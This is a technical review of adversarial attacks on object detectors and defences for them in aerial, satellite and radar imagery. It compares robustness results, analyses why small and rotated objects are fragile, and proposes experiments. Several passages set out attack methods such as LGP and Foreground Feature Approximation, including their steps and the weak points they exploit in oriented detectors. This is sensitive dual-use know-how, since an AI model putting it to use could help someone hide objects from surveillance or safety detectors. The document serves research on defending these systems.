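The VOC results are hard to interpret. The paper reports that, under attack, the new detector gained 2.4 to 2.8 points over an undefended SSD, which scored below 5. That would put the new detector below 8, less than half the score that plain adversarial training kept in the re-test under a stronger attack. The reported gains may instead be over RobustDet.

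### Which part of the design helped

Experiments that removed one part at a time gave conflicting results. On HRSC2016, replacing RobustDet's adaptive filters with MAConv raised mAP by 1.21 points on clean images and by 3.55 to 4.07 under attack. It also cut trainable parameters from 114.73 million to 41.63 million. With a ResNet-50 backbone, MAConv raised the score under the classification attack from 12.16 to 16.54, a similar gain. The reduction in parameters is the most dependable of these results because it doesn't depend on the strength of the attack.

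The paper reports a much larger effect for the consistency loss. Without it, the detector scored between 10 and 14 under attack. Adding it raised the score under DAG by 35.87 points and lowered the score on clean images by 2.95 points. That gain would put the detector between 46 and 50 under DAG, but the complete detector scored only 19.47 in the main comparison.

The 35.87 figure may be a relative gain, since an increase of 35.87% would take RobustDet's 13.54 to 18.40, close to the final score. However, the paper does not describe it this way, and it presents the other gains in points.

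If both experiments started from RobustDet's scores, MAConv accounts for 66% to 89% of the total gain under attack, and the consistency loss adds between 0.5 and 2 points. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the loss helps more than the filters. The clean scores are also inconsistent, because a gain of 1.21 and a drop of 2.95 cannot produce the reported improvement of 2.29. Repeating the test of the consistency loss would be a sensible first step for anyone building on this work.

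### Could smaller attack steps defeat it?

The paper gives PGD's budget and number of steps but not its step size. It says its settings match those of MTD, CWAT and RobustDet. Li and colleagues found that steps as large as the full budget hid RobustDet's weakness on VOC. If the paper also used steps that large, the scores of both detectors on overhead images are probably too high.

MAConv computes its weights inside each layer instead of using a separate discriminator, the part of RobustDet that failed. No term in its loss explicitly rewards separating clean from adversarial images.

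It could still develop the same weakness. Averaging a channel over the whole image is a good way to detect the uniform texture that full-size steps leave, so training may make the weights respond to that texture but not to perturbations built up in smaller steps.

The test with 150 steps of DAG is inconclusive, since RobustDet had also withstood attacks designed for detectors. An adaptive attacker could use PGD with smaller steps and add a penalty that keeps the MAConv weights near their values for the clean image. The team has published its code, so other researchers could run these tests.

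The MAConv team concedes that accuracy under attack is still too low for practical use. They add that real attacks on objects seen from above often use patches, which their experiments did not include.

### Balancing losses and classes on DIOR

Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, change the training examples instead of the detector's filters. They choose adversarial examples that maximise the loss across three outputs, namely the class, the box and the confidence that an object is present. Choi and Tian did much the same for YOLOv4 on street scenes. A class-aware loss, similar in purpose to CWAT's, is meant to keep common categories from dominating.

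The paper tests the method on PASCAL VOC and DIOR with white-box and black-box attacks, and reports substantial mAP gains under PGD and high accuracy on clean images. The VOC results call for caution because MTD and CWAT added little to plain adversarial training in the re-test.

DIOR is a better test of class balancing because it averages 8.2 objects per image, over three times as many as VOC, and includes classes as different as vehicles and airports. Even on DIOR, the extra losses are worthwhile only if they outperform plain adversarial training.

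Work outside remote sensing gives some support to combining attacks. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found that training on a mix of strong attacks with different aims, such as displacing boxes and changing labels, protected detectors better than training on any single attack. Mixing attacks is a broader change than reweighting the terms of one loss, which may be why it helped whereas MTD and CWAT added so little. The experiment would be worth repeating on the overhead images in DIOR.

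### Pretraining on overhead images

*Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images* (2024) moves adversarial examples to pretraining. The method hides parts of an image and trains a vision transformer to fill them in, while an attack perturbs the input. This pretraining needs no labels, which is useful in a field with many images and few labelled boxes. The pretrained transformer then becomes the backbone of a detector.

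On three datasets, this pretraining improved both clean accuracy and robustness over earlier pretraining methods, with or without later adversarial fine-tuning of the detector. The improvement without adversarial fine-tuning suggests that a backbone can provide some protection by itself, which the experiments on photographs had left open. The results do not show whether overhead images are better than ImageNet for robust pretraining, since that would require using the same method on both.

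### Runways seen from the air

Lébé and colleagues tested LipSSD on LARD, a dataset of runway images from flight simulators. LipSSD limits how much a change in the input can change the network's output. The images show the oblique view from a landing aircraft's camera, and most contain one very small runway. The team used no adversarial training here and computed the attacked scores on 1,000 random test images. The table gives AP50.

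| Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Attack to create false detections | Attack to hide objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |

In runway detection, LipSSD gained about 20 to 40 points under attack and lost only 0.3 on clean images. On VOC, the same design lowered the clean score from 78.7 to 56.6. The constraint may have lowered the clean score so little in runway detection because finding a runway is simpler than recognising 20 kinds of object. The constraint roughly doubled the training time but does not slow the finished detector.

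Lébé and colleagues chose the number of steps so that each attack used its full budget, which made the attacks stronger in this respect than those in the MAConv experiments. But the budget was small, with a total change of at most 1. An attack that spreads this change evenly over a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels alters each value by only 0.14 of a brightness level, while one that concentrates it on a runway of 40 by 20 pixels can alter values there by about 5 levels.

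Even so, LipSSD lost 72 of its 95 points under the classification attack. With the same budget and image size, it lost only 11.5 of 76.8 points on KITTI's street scenes. The small size of the runways is a likely reason for the difference, although the datasets also differ in classes and backgrounds.

### Adversarial examples as extra data for radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. In *A SAR Ship Detection Method Based on Adversarial Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) used adversarial examples to make up for a shortage of radar images. Their method resembles Det-AdvProp but also averages the detector's gradients over several attack steps before each update.

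Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, YOLOv3 and CenterNet were trained on three ship datasets. The table gives AP50 on clean images, averaged over the four detectors. Standard augmentation means the resizing, flipping and colour changes that each detector normally uses. The next column gives the result for the best of eight further augmentation methods, such as blending two images or erasing random areas.

| Dataset | Standard augmentation | Best further augmentation | Plain adversarial training | Full method |
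|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDD | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| SAR-Ship-Dataset | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| AIR-SARShip | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The paper's headline gains of 8, 10 and 17 points for the full method are measured against the average of the eight augmentation methods, several of which made the detectors worse. The gains over the best of the eight are 2, 5 and 10 points. The largest gain is on AIR-SARShip, which has only 21 large scenes, so the choice of test scenes could affect it considerably.

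Li, Yu and colleagues describe their detectors as more robust, although they never tested them against attacks. Their results are good evidence that adversarial examples can improve clean accuracy when data is scarce, but don't show whether a ship detector would withstand deliberate tampering with a radar image.

### Combinations that no one has tested

HRSC2016, UCAS-AOD and DIOR average between 2.8 and 9.7 objects per image. DOTA and VisDrone are far more crowded. No one appears to have published results for whole-image adversarial training of a detector with a convolutional backbone on DOTA, VisDrone or xView, so this evidence doesn't cover the most crowded overhead scenes.

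DOTA has a robustness benchmark, but it covers natural disturbances rather than attacks. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) tests detectors under 19 common corruptions and under cloud cover. Stronger backbones and designs that account for rotation both improved robustness. These would be sensible candidates for adversarial training, though the results don't show that they resist attacks.

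The experiments also cover few detectors. All the figures above for optical images under attack come from the ten-year-old SSD or modified versions of it. No one appears to have published scores under attack for Faster R-CNN, FCOS or oriented detectors with convolutional backbones after whole-image adversarial training on overhead photographs. No one appears to have applied Li and colleagues' robust-backbone recipe to DIOR or DOTA either.

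Research on attacks covers far more detectors than research on defences. *Task-Specific Importance-Awareness Matters* evaluates a targeted attack on eleven detectors using DIOR and DOTA, and extends the attack to oriented detection. Defence researchers could use the same two datasets and a similar range of detectors.

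## Small objects under robust training

Adversarial training reduces a detector's accuracy proportionally more on small objects than on large ones. The clearest measurements come from everyday photographs, but the problem is more serious in overhead images, where most objects are small. Researchers have several plausible explanations, though published results provide evidence against some of them.

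### How much accuracy small objects lose

COCO classes an object as small if it covers fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 by 32) and as large if it covers more than 9,216 (96 by 96). Li and colleagues report AP for each size group, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The table compares standard detectors with detectors adversarially trained from a robust ResNet-50 backbone. Attacked scores are for the classification attack at a budget of 4/255. The second-to-last column is the robust detector's clean AP divided by the standard detector's clean AP, and the last is the robust detector's AP under attack divided by its clean AP.

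| Detector | Object size | Standard, clean | Robust, clean | Robust, attacked | Kept after robust training | Kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | small | 24.3 | 15.0 | 5.6 | 62% | 37% |
| | medium | 44.1 | 32.4 | 14.9 | 73% | 46% |
| | large | 52.6 | 40.7 | 22.2 | 77% | 55% |
| FCOS | small | 26.4 | 16.4 | 6.4 | 62% | 39% |
| | medium | 45.5 | 33.2 | 16.0 | 73% | 48% |
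| | large | 54.4 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 75% | 55% |
| DN-DETR | small | 19.4 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 64% | 42% |
| | medium | 45.6 | 34.1 | 17.7 | 75% | 52% |
| | large | 62.0 | 49.6 | 26.7 | 80% | 54% |

The losses from robust training and from the attack compound. Under attack, the robust Faster R-CNN's AP is 23% of the standard detector's clean AP on small objects and 42% on large ones. Large objects lose more AP points (11.9 from robust training, compared with 9.3 for small objects), but their starting AP is more than twice as high.

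Li and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness at each object size depends on its clean accuracy at that size. The order of the scores supports this, because the sizes that are hardest on clean images are also hardest under attack. But robustness is not simply proportional to clean accuracy, since small objects keep 37% to 42% of their robust clean AP under attack and large ones keep 54% or 55% (last column).

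A looser version of their explanation might still hold if difficult objects of any size lose a larger share of their clean score under attack. A Faster R-CNN adversarially trained from an ordinary backbone had a clean score of 31.9 on large objects, close to the 32.4 that the more robust model scored on medium ones. Under attack, the two kept similar shares, 49% and 46%, which is consistent with this version. However, DN-DETR has the lowest clean score on small objects and keeps the largest share of it. These comparisons mix different models, so they cannot separate the effect of size from that of difficulty.

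Small objects are also more vulnerable in detectors without robust training. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) tests a transfer attack with a budget of 10/255 on standard COCO detectors. The table shows the percentage of AP that four of these detectors lost on adversarial images computed using Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and YOLOv3. RTMDet is a newer one-stage detector, and Grounding DINO was trained on both images and text.

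| Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 27.2 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| RTMDet-L | 17.1 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 11.9 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Faster R-CNN lost twice as large a share of its accuracy on small objects as on large ones. The newer Grounding DINO lost eight times as large a share, so its extra robustness is mostly on large objects. The survey describes the gap between small and large objects as smaller in newer detectors, which is true in percentage points but not in relative terms. YOLOv3, one of the two models used to compute the attack, lost slightly more on large objects than on small ones.

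Some of this loss may be ordinary sensitivity to noise. Random noise with the same limit as the attack reduced Grounding DINO's overall AP50 by 2.5%, and the attack reduced it by only 4.1%. The survey does not separate the noise results by object size.

### Objects in overhead images are smaller still

*A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean object size of 12.8 pixels in AI-TOD, an aerial dataset of 28,036 images for research on tiny objects. The mean is 55.3 pixels in DOTA and 99.5 in COCO.

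The COCO results probably understate the problem for satellite images. Li and colleagues enlarged their photographs until the shorter side measured 800 pixels, which makes an object 32 pixels wide in a 640 by 480 photograph 53 pixels wide. A car of 15 by 6 pixels in a satellite image covers less than a tenth of COCO's area limit for small objects, and it is not enlarged if the detector processes tiles at their original size.

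There is little direct evidence from overhead images. In the UCAS-AOD experiments, attacked detectors did worse on cars than on the larger aircraft, but the two classes also differ in shape, surroundings and how densely they are packed. Lébé and colleagues found a much larger loss on small runways than on street scenes, but that comparison also involves differences other than size. Comparing the same overhead detector's scores by object size before and after adversarial training would provide much better evidence.

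### Fewer pixels and more background

A large object gives the detector more pixels to average over, which helps against noise but not necessarily against an attack. Suppose each pixel of an object contributes 5 brightness levels of evidence and the detector adds them up. A 90-pixel car then supplies 450 levels, and a 9,000-pixel aircraft supplies 45,000. Random noise of plus or minus 4 levels per pixel mostly cancels out, typically shifting the car's total by about 38 levels (8%) and the aircraft's by about 380 (less than 1%).

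An attacker with a budget of 4 pushes every pixel in the harmful direction and removes 80% of the evidence from both. Real detectors do more than add up pixels, but the example shows that a low pixel count alone cannot explain the gap under a per-pixel budget. Pixel count matters more when the budget limits the total change, as in the LipSSD experiments.

Experiments with classifiers give mixed support to the pixel explanation. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), ImageNet classifiers with larger inputs were more robust to small perturbations, but their accuracy fell faster as the perturbations grew. The defences in that experiment compressed or smoothed the image, so the result may not apply to adversarial training.

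The background around an object may matter as much as its own pixels. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (Li and Shafto, 2024) reports that altering one object in a photograph can make a detector fail on another that does not overlap it. The attack worked on all five detectors tested, and generally worked better when the altered object was larger and closer to the target. In a neighbourhood of 100 by 100 pixels, a 10 by 10 object leaves 99% of the area as background, while a 90 by 90 object leaves 19%. An attacker who can edit the whole image therefore has far more surrounding pixels to use against the small object. Small objects may therefore be more vulnerable to such attacks, but target size was not among the ten factors that Li and Shafto tested.

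They also tested the detector's initial confidence and found that objects with lower confidence were easier to attack in every combination of detector and attack. If small objects start with lower confidence, the same drop in confidence would push more of them below the cut-off. This would fit Li and colleagues' explanation and mean that size matters partly because small objects are already close to being missed.

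### Coarse feature maps and few matching boxes

Detectors work on grids of features that are much coarser than the image. At a stride of 8, each cell represents 8 by 8 pixels, so a car of 15 by 6 pixels is about two cells long and less than one cell wide, and it shares those cells with the road. At a stride of 32, the car takes up about a tenth of one cell.

Coarse grids help explain why small objects are hard to detect in clean images, but the COCO results provide little evidence that they cause the extra loss from robust training. DN-DETR uses a single coarse grid, while Faster R-CNN and FCOS combine grids of several sizes. If coarseness were the main cause, DN-DETR should lose the largest share of its accuracy on small objects, but it keeps a slightly larger share than the other two, both after robust training and under attack.

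Li and colleagues suggest instead that designs meant to help with small objects stop working properly under attack. On clean images, the robust Faster R-CNN and FCOS lead DN-DETR on small objects by 2.5 and 3.9 points, but under attack the leads shrink to 0.3 and 1.1. This supports their suggestion, although the three detectors differ in many other ways.

Detectors also get less training on small objects. An anchor-based detector learns to recognise an object from the preset boxes that overlap it enough, commonly those with an IoU of at least 0.7 in the region proposal stage. A 10-pixel object inside a 32-pixel preset box has an IoU of only 0.10. On AI-TOD, Wang and colleagues found that the average object had fewer than one matching box. Adversarial training could make this worse, because an attack on the summed loss may target small objects too little, as it does rare classes.

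DN-DETR matches each object to one prediction regardless of size, yet it keeps only 64% of its clean AP on small objects, compared with 80% on large ones. Unequal matching therefore cannot explain this gap, though it may add to the loss in anchor-based detectors.

### Loss of fine texture

Adversarially trained classifiers rely less on fine detail than standard ones. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compares classifiers on filtered photographs, counting only images that each classifier recognised before filtering. An adversarially trained classifier recognised 71% of the images with fine detail removed, and a standard one recognised 16%. When only fine detail was left, the figures were less than 4% and about 17%.

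*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) describes a robust ResNet-50 that did not respond to textures such as a dog's hair or an insect's wing. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports smoother first-layer filters in a robust network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

A detector that ignores detail finer than 4 pixels can still distinguish the windows and bonnet of a car that measures 150 by 60 pixels. On a car of 15 by 6 pixels, those parts are only a few pixels across, and the detector is left with little more than a blurred rectangle that could also be a shed or a skip. This explanation fits the loss of accuracy on clean images particularly well, because it does not depend on an attacker. However, the evidence for it comes from classifiers of photographs in which the object usually fills much of the frame.

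Training on adversarial examples does not always reduce accuracy on small objects. When Chen and colleagues trained six sizes of EfficientDet with Det-AdvProp, AP on clean images changed by −0.6 to +1.9 points for small objects, with an average gain of 0.4, and rose by an average of 0.9 for large objects. The method's small perturbation budget or separate normalization layers may preserve the detail that full adversarial training discards.

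### Small shifts in the box

The same shift in a predicted box lowers IoU much more for a small object than for a large one. If a predicted box of 10 by 10 pixels is shifted 2 pixels sideways and 2 pixels down from the true box, the boxes share 64 square pixels and together cover 136. The IoU is 0.47, which fails the loosest COCO threshold of 0.5. The same shift gives a box of 100 by 100 pixels an IoU of 0.92, which passes nine of the ten thresholds.

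Li and Shafto found that an attack on the detector's total loss more easily disrupted detection of objects with a lower initial IoU. This supports the idea that poor initial placement makes a box more vulnerable.

The box attack on COCO tests more directly whether displaced boxes are the main weakness of small objects, and its results are less clear. Under this attack, the robust Faster R-CNN kept 65% of its clean AP on small objects and 68% on large ones, while FCOS kept 85% and 89%. If displaced boxes were the main weakness, these gaps should have been much wider. The classification attack did produce a much wider gap, which suggests that failing to recognise small objects is the greater problem for these two detectors.

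The reason may be that Faster R-CNN's box errors scale with the object. It predicts corrections relative to the preset box, so an error of 0.1 moves a 10-pixel box by 1 pixel and a 100-pixel box by 10, which lowers the IoU equally. DN-DETR predicts the centre of a box relative to the whole image, so a given error moves small and large boxes by the same number of pixels, which lowers the IoU more for small ones. DN-DETR kept only 66% on small objects and 84% on large ones. This fits the explanation, but DN-DETR's single coarse grid could also be responsible.

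### Possible remedies

Better robust pretraining has the clearest measured benefit for small objects under attack. Switching to the more robust of Li and colleagues' two ConvNeXt-T backbones raised small-object AP under the classification attack from 6.1 to 7.4 on Faster R-CNN, from 7.2 to 8.6 on FCOS and from 5.9 to 7.1 on DN-DETR. These are relative gains of about 20%, compared with 4% to 12% for large objects. The scores are still very low, and the best small-object result in their experiments was 9.0, from an FCOS with extra backbone layers and a narrower head.

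A higher input resolution gives an object more feature cells and more matching boxes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tests higher resolutions under attack, but only with classifiers. Models trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels were most robust when tested at 256 or 288. Enlarging a satellite image cannot add detail that the camera didn't record, and doubling its width and height quadruples the number of pixels to process.

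The benefit of enlarging an image also depends on where the attacker gains access. If a detector enlarges a 15 by 6 pixel car four times in each direction, an attacker who alters the original file controls the car's 90 pixels, while one who alters the enlarged input controls 1,440. A test that allows only the second kind of attack may underestimate how much enlargement helps against tampering in an image archive.

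Tiling avoids shrinking a large scene to fit the detector's input, but it does not enlarge the objects in it. Overlapping tiles may give some protection, because an attacker who edits the whole scene has to fool the detector on both tiles with the same pixels in the overlap. An experiment that attacks each tile separately would miss this protection, since it can change the overlap differently in each tile.

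Finer feature maps should help on clean images, but the shrinking lead of Faster R-CNN and FCOS over DN-DETR suggests that much of the benefit can disappear under attack. Anyone who adds a finer map should retrain the detector adversarially and report small-object AP on both clean and attacked images.

Other remedies change how the detector compares boxes. Wang and colleagues replace IoU with a measure based on the distance d between two boxes. For boxes of the same size, d is the distance between their centres, and the similarity is

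$$NWD = e^{-d/C}$$

where C is a constant, set to the dataset's mean object size. With C at 12.8, the 2-pixel shift in both directions gives a similarity of 0.80 for the 10-pixel box and the 100-pixel box alike. Using this measure only to match preset boxes to objects raised Faster R-CNN's AP on AI-TOD from 11.1 to 16.1. Using it only in the box loss gave 12.1, so better matching accounts for most of the benefit. *RFWNet* (2025) combines the same measure with an IoU-based loss in a detector for remote sensing.

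These changes are meant to improve accuracy on clean images. More matching boxes would also give small objects more influence on the attack during adversarial training, which might improve robustness. A more direct approach would be to average the attack's loss within each size group and then add the averages, much as CWAT does with classes. Li and colleagues suggest adversarial training designed for small objects as future work, and according to the 2024 survey, there was no known research on attacks on small objects specifically.

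### An experiment to separate the causes

Comparing cars with aircraft cannot isolate the effect of size, so an experiment should show the same cars at different sizes. It could start with aerial images at 0.1 metres per pixel, in which a car is about 45 pixels long, and make three versions of each:

1. The original image.
2. The image reduced to a quarter of its width and height, which leaves the car about 11 pixels long.
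3. The reduced image enlarged to its original size, which restores the car's length but not its fine detail.

Researchers would train one detector normally and one adversarially on each version, then compare the share of clean AP that the robust detector keeps. A drop from the first version to the third would suggest lost detail as the cause, because the car spans the same number of cells and matches the same number of preset boxes in both. A further drop in the second version would suggest coarse grids, poor matching or box overlap. Rescoring the results with an IoU threshold of 0.1 would show how much of that further drop comes from displaced boxes, and giving every car the same number of matching boxes would test the effect of matching.

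In the third version, researchers should attack the image once before enlargement and once after it, to see whether the number of pixels the attacker controls matters. A fixed attack budget could reduce the scores for the smallest cars to almost zero and hide differences between methods. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) avoids this problem for classifiers by measuring the distortion needed for 90% of attacks to succeed at each resolution. The equivalent for detectors would be the smallest budget that hides 90% of the cars detected in the clean images.

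## Attacks on box shape and angle, and oriented detectors

The results on small objects come from detectors that draw upright boxes. An oriented detector also predicts each box's rotation, which gives an attacker another output to disturb. Attacks can push the mAP of some oriented detectors below 5%, but the four described here target the class, position and size of the boxes, and none is designed to change their angle. There appear to be no published results on adversarial training for any of the well-known oriented detectors, including Oriented R-CNN, RoI Transformer, S2A-Net and the oriented YOLO models.

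### What an angle error costs

An oriented box usually consists of five numbers: the centre (x, y), the width w, the height h and the angle θ. A rectangle looks the same after half a turn, so θ needs only a 180° range. In one common convention, w is the longer side and θ runs from −90° up to, but not including, 90°.

The table shows the IoU of a predicted box that has the right centre and size but the wrong angle.

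| Object | Length to width | 5° error | 15° error | 30° error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage tank | 1 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Car | 2.5 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Long ship | 10 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

An angle error of 8 degrees puts the ship's box below an IoU threshold of 0.5. A square box rotated by any angle keeps an IoU of at least 0.71, so an attack that only rotates square boxes cannot lower AP50. This matters when an analyst wants to know which way an aircraft points, because aircraft boxes are often nearly square.

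Long, thin boxes are also sensitive to other errors. If a ship measures 100 by 10 pixels, moving its box 3.3 pixels sideways lowers the IoU to 0.5, about as much as turning it by 8 degrees. An attacker can therefore make a detector miss a ship without changing the predicted angle.

### Why the angle jumps

When a ship at 89° turns by one more degree, its angle is recorded as −90°, so the value changes by 179° though the box has hardly moved. Early oriented detectors learned each of the five box parameters separately, with a loss that grows with the numerical error. *On the Arbitrary-Oriented Object Detection* (2020) describes how this makes the loss rise suddenly at the boundary of the angle range.

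Some conventions limit the angle to a 90-degree range, so width and height also swap at the boundary. *Detecting Rotated Objects as Gaussian Distributions and Its 3-D Generalization* (2022) gives the example of a 70 by 10 box at −115°, which is outside the range, so the detector has to describe it as 10 by 70 at −25°. Most training objects are not near the boundary, so detectors learn the ordinary cases well but tend to be fragile near the boundary.

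Wang and colleagues review several remedies in their survey of oriented detection. One is to divide the angles into intervals and have the detector classify which interval the box's angle falls in. Another is to compute the loss for two equivalent descriptions of the box and keep the smaller loss. Some detectors don't predict an angle at all. Gliding Vertex, for example, predicts how far each corner of the object lies along the sides of an upright box.

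A fourth approach replaces the box with a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, an elliptical cloud with the same centre, proportions and heading. Its mean is (x, y), and its spread is

$$\Sigma = R_\theta \begin{pmatrix} w^2/4 & 0 \\ 0 & h^2/4 \end{pmatrix} R_\theta^{\top}$$

where R_θ is the matrix that rotates a point by θ, and ⊤ marks its transpose. Adding 180° to θ reverses the sign of both rotation matrices. The two changes cancel, so Σ stays the same and the numerical jump disappears. The loss then measures how far apart the predicted and true distributions are, for example with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two boxes that differ only by a rotation of Δ, with r = w/h, the divergence works out as

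$$KL = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r-\tfrac{1}{r}\right)^2 \sin^2\Delta$$

At an error of 15 degrees, this is 3.28 for the ship, 0.15 for the car and 0 for the storage tank. A loss on the angle alone would be the same for all three.

The next table compares the two kinds of loss for a 3-by-1 box whose true angle is 89°. Smooth L1 is a common regression loss, computed here on the angle in radians.

| Predicted angle | Actual rotation error | IoU | Smooth L1 loss | KL divergence |
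|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88° | 1° | 0.97 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| −1° | 90° | 0.20 | 1.07 | 3.56 |
| −90° | 1° | 0.97 | 2.62 | 0.001 |

Smooth L1 gives its highest loss to a nearly perfect box, while the KL divergence ranks the three predictions sensibly. However, the KL divergence has a low point at each end of the angle range. *GauCho* (2025), which uses this box as its example, suggests that the second low point may prevent the network from learning the angle properly. *Fourier Series Coder* (2026) likewise finds that Gaussian losses ease the discontinuity but can leave the angle ambiguous.

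Two ships at 89° and −90° look almost identical, yet the network has to output very different angle values for them. Its output may therefore change steeply with small changes to the image, and an output halfway between the two would put the box at a right angle to the ship. Objects with angles near ±90° could be unusually easy to attack, though no one appears to have tested this.

### LGP: class, size and position

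Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, developed an attack called LGP that works on many kinds of detector with the same settings. It needs white-box access and repeats the following steps up to 50 times per image:

1. Find ten candidate boxes for each object, five with the highest IoU and five with the highest scores, and follow their closest matches as the image changes.
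2. Push the class of these candidates towards background, their width and height towards three times the original values, and their position away from the true box.
3. Penalise visible changes, especially outside the objects. Once an object is no longer detected, stop favouring changes to its pixels.

The size part of LGP's loss compares only width and height, and the target box keeps its original angle. The position part includes the IoU, which depends on the angle if the attacker computes it between rotated boxes. LGP may therefore rotate some boxes as a side effect, but its loss doesn't specify a particular rotation.

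The table gives AP50, averaged over the classes, on the DOTA-v1.0 validation set. All detectors use ResNet-50 backbones, but ReDet's is modified to handle rotation.

| Detector | Clean | LGP |
|---|---|---|
| Oriented R-CNN | 83.3 | 4.0 |
| Gliding Vertex | 81.3 | 23.1 |
| RoI Transformer | 86.5 | 20.8 |
| ReDet | 83.3 | 22.0 |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 74.7 | 10.2 |
| Rotated FCOS | 78.7 | 4.9 |
| S2A-Net | 81.2 | 5.2 |
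| AO2-DETR | 85.0 | 8.6 |

The three detectors that still scored above 20 are not necessarily more robust. Li, Xu and colleagues describe LGP as weak against these detectors, and tried having it follow more candidates per object. When they raised the number of candidates chosen by IoU from 5 to 50, RoI Transformer's score fell from 20.8 to 9.0.

On Oriented R-CNN, LGP lowered mAP to 21.6 with the class loss alone. Adding the size loss lowered it to 10.9, and adding the position loss lowered it only slightly further, to 10.5. But LGP has no fixed perturbation budget, and the images also became more distorted when the size loss was added, so part of the extra 10.7-point drop may come from larger changes to the pixels.

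Even LGP, an attack that favours changing the objects, depends partly on changing the background. When Li, Xu and colleagues blocked all changes to the background, Oriented R-CNN's score under LGP rose from 4.0 to 19.0. Under ordinary PGD on the box outputs, it rose from 10.0 to 54.4. This supports the suggestion that much of an attack's effect on small objects comes from changes to their background.

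A PGD attack on the box outputs of an undefended Oriented R-CNN cut its mAP from 83.3 to 50.7 at a budget of 1/255, and to 15.1 at 4/255. The box outputs help determine the rotation, so this attack comes closer to an angle attack than LGP does. However, the results do not separate angle errors from errors of position or size.

### Foreground Feature Approximation: the shared backbone

*FFA* (2024) introduces Foreground Feature Approximation, which mainly attacks the backbone's features instead of the detector's final outputs. It superimposes ten training images to make a blended image without recognisable objects, then changes the pixels inside each detected box until the early features there resemble those of the blended image.

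Two smaller terms in the loss push the class towards background and move the centre of the box. The box term uses only the distance between the predicted and true centres, so it ignores size and angle. Attacking with only the feature term reduced Oriented R-CNN's mAP from 83.3 to 11.2, so an attacker can disable an oriented detector without using its boxes to compute the perturbation.

The paper tests seven detectors on DOTA at an IoU threshold of 0.5. In the table below, the white-box column gives each detector's mAP when the attacker has full knowledge of it. The next column gives the detector's average mAP under attacks computed on the other six, and the last gives the average mAP of the other six under attacks computed on that detector.

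| Detector | Clean | White-box | Attacked from the others | Others attacked from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oriented R-CNN | 84.1 | 3.3 | 38.8 | 20.5 |
| Gliding Vertex | 80.9 | 21.6 | 36.3 | 32.7 |
| RoI Transformer | 87.4 | 18.0 | 39.1 | 33.1 |
| ReDet | 83.5 | 19.6 | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| S2A-Net | 81.0 | 4.5 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 78.9 | 8.5 | 37.0 | 46.6 |
| Rotated FCOS | 77.6 | 9.2 | 37.7 | 40.1 |

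Oriented R-CNN was by far the best source for a transfer attack. The source and target detectors use the same type of backbone, which probably makes transfer easier than it would be against an unknown system, because an attack on ResNet-50 features transfers best to other ResNet-50 features.

*FFA* attributes its attack's strong transfer to the feature term. Across all 42 pairs of different detectors, the attack reduced average mAP to 38.9, compared with 42.3 for LGP. But by the paper's own measure, its perturbations were more visible than LGP's on every detector, and Li, Xu and colleagues found that more visible perturbations tend to transfer better. The 3.4-point advantage is therefore weak evidence for the feature term, because the two attacks did not share a perturbation budget.

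The white-box comparison with LGP is also doubtful. Five of the seven LGP scores match those in LGP's own paper to the decimal, although the clean scores of the same detectors differ, so the LGP scores may not come from the 1,500 DOTA tiles used for the new attack. *FFA* selected those tiles from more than 5,000. Filtering can make a dataset easier or harder to attack, so the absolute scores may not hold for DOTA as a whole.

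A second version of the attack replaces one class with another and leaves the box in place. On UCAS-AOD, it made detectors label aircraft as athletics tracks. Oriented R-CNN's mAP fell from 90.1 to 18.7, but most of its boxes stayed accurate. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, the detector produced 2,876 boxes with the false label, compared with 3,505 boxes on clean images. The attack transferred poorly for vehicles. When it was computed on Oriented R-CNN, the other detectors kept an mAP of 61 to 66, compared with about 80 to 85 on clean images.

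### Stretching and moving upright boxes

Two other attacks target box geometry, but only for upright boxes. Dai (2024), in *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, observes that maximising YOLOv4's usual box loss has limited influence on a box's width and height. The method adds a term that lengthens the longer side and shortens the shorter one, and another, based on the boxes' areas, that prevents the attack from changing only one of the sides.

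The method reduced YOLOv4's mAP on NWPU VHR-10 from 89.52% to 0.8% with a budget of 6/255 and ten steps. The same attack without deformation left 3.08%, but this comparison overstates the improvement because an undeformed attack with different loss weights had already reached 2.36%. Dai also tried 100 weights for the new term and reported the best result, on a test set of only 160 images. The gains on DIOR were at most about two points, and on the largest YOLOv5 model an existing attack with variable step sizes did slightly better.

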